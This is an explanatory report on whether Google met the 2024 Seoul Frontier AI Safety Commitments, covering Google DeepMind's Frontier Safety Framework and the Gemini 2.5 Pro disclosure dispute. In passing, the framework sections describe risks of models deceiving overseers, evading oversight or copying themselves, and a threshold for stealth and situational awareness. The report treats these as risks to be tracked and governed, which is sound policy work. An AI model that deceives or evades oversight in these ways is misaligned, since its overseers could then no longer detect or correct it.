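# Google and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul Summit: What It Promised and Whether It Complied

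## What Google agreed to at the Seoul summit

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a voluntary pledge on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, on behalf of sixteen companies, including Google. Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks from its models it would consider intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, produced the company's document, the Frontier Safety Framework.

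### The summits and the signatories

The summit series began on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 governments signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Seven companies, including Google DeepMind, had published safety policies after British encouragement, according to a minister's written statement to the UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Companies at the summit also agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Britain launched a state testing body there, the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (UK AISI).

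The Seoul summit was a smaller event. Leaders met by video on 21 May and ministers met in person the next day, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. The governments agreed on three documents, which are listed in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a separate text that only companies and similar organisations signed.

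Nine of the first sixteen companies to sign were American: Google, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. On 7 February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit opened, the British government added four more companies. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai.

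Google signed the commitments as a company, and they cover whichever part of it builds or releases a model. The official list of signatories has "Google", while the UK government's press release of the same day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, has "Google / Google DeepMind" and includes a statement from Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel. In practice, Google DeepMind does most of the work of meeting the commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a compilation of the signatories' documents by the research non-profit METR, lists the laboratory's Framework and no separate one from Google.

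### One dated duty, eight continuing ones and a list of good practices

The official text is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, keeps a plain copy. The text is little more than a page or two long, and its promises vary considerably in strength.

Only one of the commitments has a deadline. Signatories agreed to show how they were meeting the commitments "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the summit in France. The UK government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, exempted companies that had already published one ("unless they have already done so"). This mattered to Google because Google DeepMind had published the first version of its framework days before the Seoul summit. Paragraph VIII refers to the safety framework "as described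 under I-VI", so a framework without thresholds would fall short even if it was published on time.

The duties in paragraphs I to VIII continue after the deadline. They fall under three outcomes: managing risk (I to V), accountability inside the company (VI) and transparency to outsiders (VII and VIII).

Before its numbered paragraphs, the text lists "current best practices" that the companies affirm they will implement. These include red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults), cybersecurity, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images. Some items are weakly worded, such as a promise "to work toward information sharing". A much firmer item, easy to overlook because it appears in this opening list, commits companies to publicly report what their models can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate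 or inappropriate. This is the closest the text comes to requiring a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests.

The table turns the numbered paragraphs into questions that an outsider can try to answer.

| Paragraph | Question to check | What affects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| I | Did the company assess the model's risks before deploying it, and did it consider how well its safeguards work? | Assessment before and during training, and use of outside evaluations, are due only "as appropriate" |
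| II | Are there thresholds for intolerable risk? Does the company explain how it chose them, give examples, and monitor how close its models are? | Home governments contribute "as appropriate"; it should be possible to tell when a model has crossed a threshold |
| III | Does the company explain how it will choose and apply safeguards, including security for the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)? | The text sets no minimum level of security |
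| IV | Is there an explicit process for a model that reaches a threshold, and does it include stopping if safeguards cannot bring the risk down? | The company makes its own assessment of the remaining risk |
| V | Does the company keep improving its risk assessments, thresholds and safeguards? | No measure of how much is enough |
| VI | Has the company given named roles the responsibility and resources to carry out I to V, and does it review the arrangement? | "Sufficient" resources have no definition |
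| VII | Does the company publish how it is carrying out I to VI, and share more with trusted bodies where it cannot publish? | An exception covers added risk and sensitive commercial information |
| VIII | Does the company explain what part outsiders play in assessing its models, its framework and its adherence to that framework? | The words "how, if at all" |

Compliance with paragraphs V and VI is the hardest to judge. *New voluntary commitments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that reviewed the text when it was released, marked both "too meta to evaluate". That is a little harsh on VI, because outsiders can check whether a company has described a governance structure, though they cannot see whether the people in it have the time and authority they need. The post also pointed out that a company can pass every item on such a checklist even if its thresholds are too high or its safeguards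 too weak to matter.

Paragraph II also does not define "severe" risk, and the commitments contain no list of risks that companies must cover. According to the UK government, ministers at Seoul agreed the next day that severe risks could come from a model that gives meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or from one able to evade human oversight, for example by deception or by copying itself autonomously. The United States signed the ministers' statement. The statement gives readers some basis for asking whether a company's thresholds cover the right dangers.

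### What counts as a breach

The qualifier "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight paragraphs. In paragraph I, it applies to assessment before and during training and to the use of results from internal and external evaluations, but not to assessment before deployment. A company that released a frontier model without first assessing its risks would therefore break the pledge, but one that assessed the model itself and consulted nobody could argue that outside testing had not been appropriate in that case.

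The commitments also distinguish between "will" and "should". Companies *will* set thresholds and say what happens when a model reaches one, and they *should* explain the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. In a text like this, "should" usually marks an expectation, so a framework with unexplained thresholds falls short of paragraph II without breaking its central promise.

The phrase "how, if at all" in paragraph VIII frees companies from any duty to involve governments, academics or the public, but still requires them to say whether they do. A company can meet this requirement by saying that no outsiders took part, but not by saying nothing. This explains why the campaign group PauseAI, in its complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, accused Google of breaking the "spirit" of paragraph I but of "explicitly" violating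 paragraph VIII. Even the second charge depends on reading paragraph VIII as requiring an explanation for each model. A general account of the company's practice, given once in its framework, might satisfy the wording.

Paragraph VII lets a company withhold information whose release would increase risk, or would expose commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* identified this at the time as a limit on the transparency promise. The company makes this judgment, and outsiders cannot check it without seeing the information. The company should still share the details with trusted bodies, including its home government, as appropriate. The exception covers only the implementation of paragraphs I to VI, so it does not apply to the promise in the opening list to report capabilities and limitations.

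Because the science is young, the commitments also let companies change their approach, provided they say so publicly and give reasons. A company can therefore raise a threshold or drop a safeguard without breaching the commitments, as long as the new approach still serves the three outcomes. Making such a change without announcing it, or without giving a reason, would be a breach.

The commitments set no deadline for reports on individual models. Paragraph I requires a risk assessment before deployment, but the text does not require the company to publish the results by then. A late model card serves transparency less well than a prompt one, but without a deadline it is hard to say whether it breaches the commitments.

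The text also does not define deployment. The term could cover a free public preview, a release to paying developers and use by the company's own engineers, but a company could argue that it excludes some of these. *New voluntary commitments* calls it regrettable that the text says nothing about internal deployment, where a laboratory uses a model to do its own AI research. However, Paragraph I covers "the AI lifecycle", which arguably includes internal use.

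The commitments are also limited to frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". They may therefore not cover Google's smaller or cheaper models, and anyone alleging a breach must first show that the model was at the frontier when Google released it.

### Google's home government

Paragraphs I, II and VII each give a role to a signatory's "home government", which the text defines as the government of the country where the organisation is headquartered. Google's home government is that of the United States. The annual report of its parent company, Alphabet (*Form 10-K*), lists Alphabet's principal offices in Mountain View, California.

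The point is easy to miss because Google DeepMind was founded and is based in London; TechRepublic's *UK AI Safety Summit* calls it "U.K.-based". If the laboratory had signed alone, Britain would have a good claim to be its home government. The double name in the British press release slightly supports that claim, but the official list, which names only "Google", is the better guide.

UK AISI is therefore not Google's home-government tester. It could still test Google's models under paragraph I, either as an independent evaluator or as a body that the US government deems appropriate, but Google only "should" consider outside results "as appropriate". Releasing a model without giving UK AISI early access would not break the commitments, though it might be inconsistent with what companies accepted at Bletchley. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that summit,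 gave governments a role in testing models "developed within their countries", which fits a London laboratory far better than a rule based on headquarters would. The minister's statement that month also welcomed company commitments to let the British institute test models before release. Those understandings were loose too. Computer Weekly noted an April 2024 Politico report that three of four major developers had yet to provide the access they had agreed to.

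In the US, Google's home country, the government body that tests AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. On 5 May 2026, almost two years after the Seoul summit, CAISI announced an agreement with Google DeepMind that provides for evaluations before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

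### The force of the pledge

The commitments are voluntary, name no body to judge whether a company has kept them, and set no penalty for breaking them. In the British press release, Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt models that pose extreme risks, and added that the pledge "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, called the commitments a foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, made the more modest and perhaps more realistic prediction that they would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

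The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* headed its account of the summit "Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient". When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory rules, a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". That August, Bengio (2024) argued in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers* that voluntary promises should become legal ones because companies should not "grade their own homework". He noted that the bill's requirements closely matched what many companies had already promised at Seoul and to the White House.

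The British government followed up with a conference in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November 2024. Its announcement, *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*, described the conference as a forum for exchanging ideas on best practice, and the programme included no review of compliance. In *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, AISI invited papers on "Who should set thresholds and why?" and on what companies should share publicly, with selected groups, or only with governments. Six months after the signing, AISI, the institute closest to the commitments, still regarded some of their central terms as open research questions.

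In July 2025 the technology secretary was asked in a parliamentary question for an assessment of Google's compliance in relation to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that UK AISI was in discussions with the major developers, including Google DeepMind (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). Clark welcomed Google's latest framework but did not say whether the company had complied.

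## Checking Google's published framework against the commitments

Google met the deadline. Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, four days before Google signed the commitments, and version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris summit opened. Version 1.0 alone was arguably enough, given the exemption for earlier frameworks. It set thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. A CCL is a level of capability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with published policies of this kind, all among the twenty signatories.

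It is harder to say whether the Framework contains what paragraphs I to VI ask for, partly because Google has rewritten it three times.

### Four versions in 23 months

Version 2.0 began to address deceptive alignment, the risk that a model deliberately works against human control while appearing to cooperate. It also set out procedures for deploying models that people could misuse, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*.

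Version 3.0, of 22 September 2025, added a CCL for harmful manipulation and widened the use of safety cases, which are reasoned, reviewable arguments that the risks tied to a CCL have been reduced to an acceptable level. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained that Google had previously reviewed safety cases before external launches and would now also review them for large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities.

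Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. It also raised the recommended security for models that reach a misuse CCL and merged misalignment, previously an exploratory topic, with machine learning research. It was still the newest version in late September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). The following month, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still used the same two tiers of thresholds, and Google does not appear to have published a newer version of the framework since.

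*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post on the Frontier Risk Substack by a member of a team at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the most detailed outside assessment of the new edition. A disclaimer says the views are the author's own, not GovAI's. The author calls version 3.1 "a meaningful improvement", praises the TCLs for making Google act before a risk becomes severe, and welcomes the clearer account of the process. The author also tentatively approves of Google keeping a single framework when Anthropic and OpenAI had written separate documents for their legal obligations in California and the EU. The criticisms mostly concern vague thresholds, weak outside scrutiny and governance, which are also the areas where version 3.1 fits the Seoul text least well.

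### The thresholds and the security levels

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has five CCLs and two TCLs.

| Domain | Threshold | What puts a model at this level | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Uplift TCL | It helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm | None stated |
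| CBRN | Uplift level 1 CCL | It helps the same actors enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyber | Uplift level 1 CCL | It helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Level 1 CCL (exploratory) | It can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, adding expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ |
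| AI research and misalignment | Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL | It understands its setting and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | None stated |
| AI research and misalignment | Acceleration level 1 CCL | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Level 3 |
| AI research and misalignment | Automation level 1 CCL | It can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Level 4 |

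Google takes its security levels from a scale that RAND, an American research institute, devised for protecting model weights from theft. It adopts RAND's goals for each level but not RAND's specific measures. Google also added a level 2+, which extends RAND's level 2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Google's examples include background checks for staff with sensitive access, dedicated insider-risk teams, and a team that hunts for intruders and can respond around the clock.

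### How Google takes a model through the process

The process has five stages, and the cyber CCL shows how they fit together.

Google's staff start by using internal expertise and outside research to identify which risks could be significant or severe, then write scenarios for how the harm might come about. The cyber CCL, which came out of this work, measures how much a model helps attackers compared with a baseline without generative AI.

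Google next assesses inherent risk, which is what the model could contribute to an attack if it had no safeguards. It does a "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. This assessment relies mainly on early warning evaluations, tests of dangerous capabilities built around the scenarios. Testers try to give the model suitable tools and extra computing power, since real attackers may do the same. A later version of the model needs another full assessment only if it has meaningfully improved and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

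Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. Reaching it is an early sign that a model may reach the CCL before its next assessment. Gemini 3.7 Flash was at the alert threshold for cyber in August 2026, according to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). A model that reaches an alert threshold triggers a response plan, which usually consists of mitigations. However, if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Google can have good reasons to move it, such as a test that has proved too easy, but this option means that an alert does not commit Google to any particular safeguard.

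The third stage is mitigation. Google recommends Security Level 2+ for the weights of a model at the cyber CCL. For external releases, it also develops deployment mitigations, which may include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring use, suspending accounts, verifying users and fixing jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards).

Google then assesses the residual risk, which is what remains with these measures in place. It runs automated tests and red-teaming exercises, and considers how many people will have access to the model and how often attackers have tried to misuse similar models. A model that reaches a CCL also needs a safety case.

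Finally, what the document calls "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google can release the model externally only after that decision. It may revise the safety case later if monitoring turns up new information.

For the cyber CCL, Google recommends Level 2+ security, which is aimed at insiders and non-state attackers, although it acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that is very good at cyber attacks. It argues that automated cyber-defence and social adaptation would limit the damage from a theft, so stronger security probably wouldn't justify the harm to innovation. This choice is compatible with the pledge because Paragraph III sets no minimum level of security, but it leaves the weights less well protected against those states.

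### Risk assessment before release (paragraph I)

The critical capability assessment meets the central duty in paragraph I, which is to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google may skip the assessment for "low-risk" external releases, such as access for a small number of trusted testers, if the governance function finds the risk acceptable even assuming the model has reached a threshold. This exception is reasonable because Google must still judge the risk, using a pessimistic assumption.

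Internal use is a bigger gap because Google ties the full assessment to the first *external* release, and version 3.1 contains no equivalent duty before employees start using a model. Google says its risk management runs throughout development, "as appropriate", and promises periodic assessments of internal use once a model reaches the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. But a capable model could be in use inside the company for some time before the one assessment the Framework firmly requires. Whether that conflicts with paragraph I depends on how much weight a reader gives its phrase "the AI lifecycle".

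### Explanations, examples and outside input (paragraph II)

Google does well on monitoring how close its models are to a threshold. Its alert thresholds exist for this purpose, and it can run the tests more often if progress speeds up.

Google explains its choice of thresholds only briefly. It identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, and sets each CCL at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. It does not say which paths it considered or how much harm it counts as severe. The three misuse CCLs all depend on the phrase "severe scale", which Google does not define by a number of deaths or an amount of financial loss. The Frontier Risk post makes a similar complaint about the two CBRN thresholds, which differ only in that one concerns significant harm and the other severe harm. The post also calls the Stealth and Situational Awareness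 TCL, which it considers arguably the most important TCL to get right, "notably vague", and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

A model reaches the threshold for accelerating AI research when its use has already substantially accelerated AI progress, so Google could confirm the crossing only after the effect had begun. Google says it may use evidence of its own research progress, as well as tests, to judge how close a model is. This is sensible, but outsiders cannot see most of that evidence.

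Version 3.1 contains no concrete example of an intolerable situation. The CBRN thresholds refer to "reference scenarios" without describing them. Google has reason to keep the details of a weapons scenario private, but it could give an outline, such as the kind of target and the rough number of casualties, without helping an attacker. Some of this material may be in reports on individual models. The Gemini 4 Argon report has sections on threat models for CBRN, cyber and manipulation. Because paragraph II says companies "should" give examples, their absence from the Framework is a shortfall but probably not a breach.

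Google has also disclosed little about outside input. Flynn and colleagues wrote that version 3.0 built on collaborations with experts in industry, academia and government, but they named none. In version 3.1, Google says it will involve outside experts "as needed" and may engage governments "where appropriate". It does not say who advised on the thresholds or whether the US government helped set them. The Frontier Risk post points out that the document also does not specify when Google would consult outsiders or what information they would receive. Anthropic, by comparison, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

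### When Google may accept a risk (paragraphs III and IV)

Under Paragraph III, a company must explain how it will choose and apply safeguards, and the process described above meets that requirement fairly well. Paragraph IV is more demanding because, in the extreme case, the company must not develop or deploy the model at all.

Google DeepMind comes close to this on deployment. External release of a model at a threshold requires a finding that the residual risk is acceptable, and Google states that the process should prevent the deployment of models that pose unacceptable risks. Version 3.1 contains no equivalent promise on development. Google requires deployment mitigations for external releases and, for AI research and misalignment, for "high-risk" internal uses, but never for further development. To continue developing a model at a CCL, Google needs only adequate security, a condition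 it can meet in several ways.

The document touches on the extreme case in its passage on disclosure. If a model reaches a CCL and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google *aims* to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities. It does not commit to stopping work on the model at that point. Google could reply that its acceptance rules already imply a halt, since a model that fails them is not acceptable for further development. That is a fair reading, but the Seoul text asks for an explicit process, and Google leaves the most important step implicit.

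The framework also lets Google consider what other public models can do and how well protected they are when it decides whether a misuse risk is acceptable. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a rival's model is similarly capable and has few safeguards. Google may also depart from the recommended security level if its protection matches or exceeds that of similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

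Google uses one baseline to set the threshold and another to accept the risk. A model reaches the cyber CCL when it adds severe expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. Google can then approve its release because it adds little harm compared with a world that already contains a rival's badly protected model. The test in paragraph IV is whether the risk has fallen when measured against the original threshold, and it may not have fallen at all. There is a real argument for taking rivals' models into account, since keeping Google's model back protects few people if attackers can already download an equally dangerous one. But if every developer reasoned in this way, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest.

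The misuse safeguards do not apply to models used inside Google, so employees could use a model at the cyber CCL without the deployment mitigations that outside users would face. Google believes that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by insiders. For models that reach a threshold in AI research and misalignment, however, Google must also mitigate the risks of high-risk internal use. Google's examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. These examples are sensible, and the second covers the use that most worries critics of internal deployment, but Google decides which other uses count as high-risk.

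Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and says that mitigations should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". The Seoul text allows for judgment but does not mention innovation as a reason for letting a risk stay above a threshold.

### Making safety depend on other companies

In Version 2.0, Google included a more direct condition, writing that its adoption of the Framework's protocols "may depend" on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, objected that the Seoul text contains no such condition. Johnston is right about the wording. Paragraphs I to VI describe what each company will do, and none makes a duty depend on a competitor's behaviour.

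Google's reason is that some mitigations do little for society unless the whole field adopts them. This is most convincing for securing model weights, because expensive protection at Google achieves much less if thieves can steal an equally capable model from a less careful company. The reasoning does not extend well to the rest of the Framework, because Google learns what a model can do by testing it before release, whether or not other companies test theirs.

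The commitments allow a company to change its approach, and "may depend" in version 2.0 could count as advance notice of such a change. But a company that dropped a safeguard because its rivals had none would struggle to show that it was still serving the three outcomes.

In version 3.1, Google softens the wording to say that these mitigations are most effective when the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption would protect society only if others provided similar protection. This describes how well the measures work and no longer suggests that Google might not follow the Framework. The change removes the clearest conflict with the Seoul text, but some of the old condition remains. For a model that can fully automate AI research, Google recommends Security Level 4 but emphasises that the whole field must adopt it. Google may also treat security as adequate when it matches that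 of similar models, so a competitor's weak protection can still lower the level that Google applies.

### Improvement and governance (paragraphs V and VI)

Four editions in 23 months are reasonable evidence of the continuing work that Google committed to in paragraph V. Google has also promised to review at least once a year whether the Framework is adequate and whether Google has followed it, but it has not promised to publish the findings.

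The governance section of version 3.1 is a single paragraph in which Google says that it has a "well-established and comprehensive" internal structure, that it has clearly allocated responsibilities at all levels, and that legal, compliance and safety reviews have escalation procedures. The section names no committee, job title or budget. According to the Frontier Risk post, Google does not explain who makes which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. Google also does not identify the "appropriate governance function" that approves every risky release.

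This does not prove that Google has broken paragraph VI, because Google may have assigned the roles and resources internally. But paragraph VII also requires openness about governance, and outsiders have almost no information on that subject to check.

In August 2026, Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind and into its global affairs division, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which reported fears that the team would lose access and independence. Because version 3.1 names no teams, a reader cannot tell whether this one had any role in carrying out the Framework, or who would take it over after the move.

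## Checking what Google did when it released models

Most of the dispute over Google's compliance concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released it on 25 March 2025, seven weeks after version 2.0 of the Framework, and published nothing that day about how it had tested the model for severe risks. The commitments almost certainly applied. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes Google's claim that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which would put it at the frontier.

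### How the information came out

TIME and PauseAI give the fullest accounts of what happened next.

| Date in 2025 | Days since release | What Google did or disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental", with no safety results |
| 2 April | 8 | Tells Nolan and Kahn that it tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | 9 | Tells TechCrunch that there is no model card because the release is experimental |
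| 16 April | 22 | Publishes a short model card that does not mention outside testing |
| 28 April | 34 | Expands the card to 17 pages, with results for dangerous capabilities and a mention of unnamed "third party external testers" |
| Late June | About 90 | Publishes a longer technical report, still without naming the testers |
| 29 August | 157 | Names Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis to TIME, and says UK AISI received the model only after its release |

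Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the first card "meager", according to Fortune. Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

The April update was much more informative. Google revised it on 9 May to cover a newer preview, and the revised edition, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), gives results for both versions. The March model reached no CCL, but it reached the alert threshold for helping with cyber attacks. It solved 11 of 28 medium challenges and 4 of 12 hard ones on a new benchmark covering several stages of an attack. Google set the hard challenges at the level of an experienced professional. It responded to the results by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. Experts found that the model's answers in biology and in radiological and nuclear science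 were often more detailed and accurate than earlier models' answers, but not consistently good enough to get a user through the most difficult steps.

The evidence was thinner in other areas. Google had no dedicated test for the CCL on accelerating AI research. It concluded that the model had "likely" not reached that level based on its weak scores on a set of research engineering tasks. Google's own staff did no open-ended assessment of chemical risks. The outside testers covered chemistry, but Google did not report their CBRN results in the card.

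### The "experimental" label

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the company used experimental releases to make a model available in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and would publish a model card at the production launch. TIME pointed out that Google had already opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, days before Doshi gave this explanation. Her policy would be reasonable only for a much smaller trial.

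Google also weakened the distinction in a footnote to the May card, which explained that the model it had called "Preview" in April was the same "Experimental" model dated 25 March. Google had therefore released the model without a card three weeks before publishing one on 16 April.

### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, accusing the company of failing to honour the commitments. The page for PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 parliamentarians as signatories, though press reports mentioned 60. The 63 are 14 MPs, 20 peers, two bishops and 27 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They include Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights.

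The signatories demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and that it publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models. They also asked it to state, for each release, which government agencies and independent testers took part in testing and exactly when.

The letter is imprecise about timing. It describes a "minimal" model card that appeared a month after release, which conflates the short card of 16 April with the much fuller update of 28 April. Its complaint about outside testing is better supported, because Google had still not said publicly whether any government had tested the model.

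Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Nolan (2025) quoted a spokesperson who said that models undergo rigorous checks "as part of our development process", including by UK AISI, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Most readers would take this to mean that the institute had checked the model before its public release, but Google told TIME that the institute had not. The statement may still be literally true, since Google went on developing Gemini 2.5 after March, but it leaves out the timing of the check, which matters most.

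### Testing before release (paragraph I)

In the background paper to the letter, PauseAI alleges that Google broke the spirit of paragraph I because its first safety report came almost a month late and did not mention outside testing. Paragraph I requires Google to assess the model before releasing it, and neither point shows that Google failed to do so. Google says it did the assessment, and its critics have produced no evidence that it didn't.

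But Google's claim was narrower than it sounds. The spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that testing before release included "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Google's model card uses those terms for standard safety tests, which check for things like hate speech, dangerous content and harm to children. It covers the tests against the CCLs in a separate section, and Google does not say when it ran them.

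Google does say in that section that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, gave it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL. Its alert thresholds are meant to allow this kind of inference from one model to the next. Google may have relied on this reasoning when it released Gemini 2.5 in March. That would count as a risk assessment, and the prediction turned out to be correct. But it is a weaker basis for release than testing the model itself, especially since the model's cyber skills had improved enough to set off an alert.

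The late access for UK AISI is a more serious criticism than either of PauseAI's points. A large part of the reason for having a government tester is that it can warn people before a release, which it cannot do if it receives the model after the public does. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed Google about its outside testing. Its *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the testers could send queries to the model with its safety filters turned off, and that the longest test lasted between three and five weeks. However, that account concerns the preview of 6 May, so it doesn't establish whether anyone outside Google tested the model before 25 March.

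Even if nobody outside Google tested the model, Google would probably not have broken paragraph I, because of the qualifier "as appropriate". But the paragraph clearly encourages outside testing, and Google has not shown that any took place before the release.

### Publishing the results (paragraph VII)

Google's best defence against the charge of lateness is that the commitments set no deadline, and it had published a good deal by 28 April. But a promise with no time limit means very little, since a company could keep it by reporting on a model it had already withdrawn. It is therefore sensible to read the commitments as requiring publication within a reasonable time. Five weeks is long for a model that anyone can use, though Google was not unusual. TIME noted that OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and that xAI had still published none for Grok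 4, which it released in July.

The exception for sensitive information does not explain the delay, because Google published the results in April. If it already had the CCL results on 25 March, it could have released at least a summary with the model. Otherwise, it released the model based on the Gemini 2.0 tests and its standard safety checks, which makes the doubts under paragraph I more serious. Google's statements at the time fit either possibility.

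The delay therefore went against the purpose of paragraph VII but did not clearly breach its wording. Nolan and Kahn also measured the delay against Google's July 2023 White House pledge to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. That pledge is more specific about individual models but is not part of the Seoul commitments.

### Explaining the role of outsiders (paragraph VIII)

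The strongest charge concerns outside testing. Google published nothing about it for the first 34 days after the model's release. When Nolan and Kahn asked whether Google had submitted the model to the British or American government institutes, it did not answer. In the April update, Google disclosed that it had used outside testers. According to PauseAI, it did not name them in the reports that followed up to June, or state whether governments had taken part.

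Google partly explained how the testing worked. The Future of Life Institute found that Google had described its testers as civil society and commercial organisations, selected for their expertise and free to choose their own methods. Google paid them for their time, and its own experts rated the severity of their findings and wrote the reports. Paragraph VIII asks companies to explain how outsiders are involved but does not expressly require names, so this description may meet the requirement for the private testers.

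Paragraph VIII lists governments among the outsiders whose role a company should explain. Google did not explain their role for five months, and then did so in a statement to TIME. The replies that TIME reported covered only the British institute and private testers, and did not mention Google's home government, the United States. Unless a general account of company practice is enough, Google failed to comply with paragraph VIII for Gemini 2.5 Pro from March until at least August 2025.

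### Gemini 3 Pro: results on the day of release

Google did much better with its next major release, Gemini 3 Pro, which it launched on 18 November 2025. The launch post linked to the model card, and The Stack, a technology news site, quoted from the separate safety report the same day. Google again used a provisional label, "in preview", but this time it did not treat the label as a reason to delay publishing the documents.

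The launch post, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, also stated that UK AISI had received early access and that Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode had independently assessed the model. Google held back Deep Think, a mode with more capacity to reason, so that safety testers could examine it first. Three weeks after the launch, Google DeepMind agreed to widen its work with UK AISI to include joint research and publications. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that the company had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models, though for Gemini 2.5 Pro this happened only after the release.

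Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is less specific about who did what. It refers to the outside testers only as "third party evaluator(s)", so a reader cannot match a finding to an organisation. It also omits the dates of their work, which the parliamentarians had asked for. Google does disclose that these testers used a "similar earlier version" of the model. It judged that their results still applied because its own tests had found no material change in capability in the final version.

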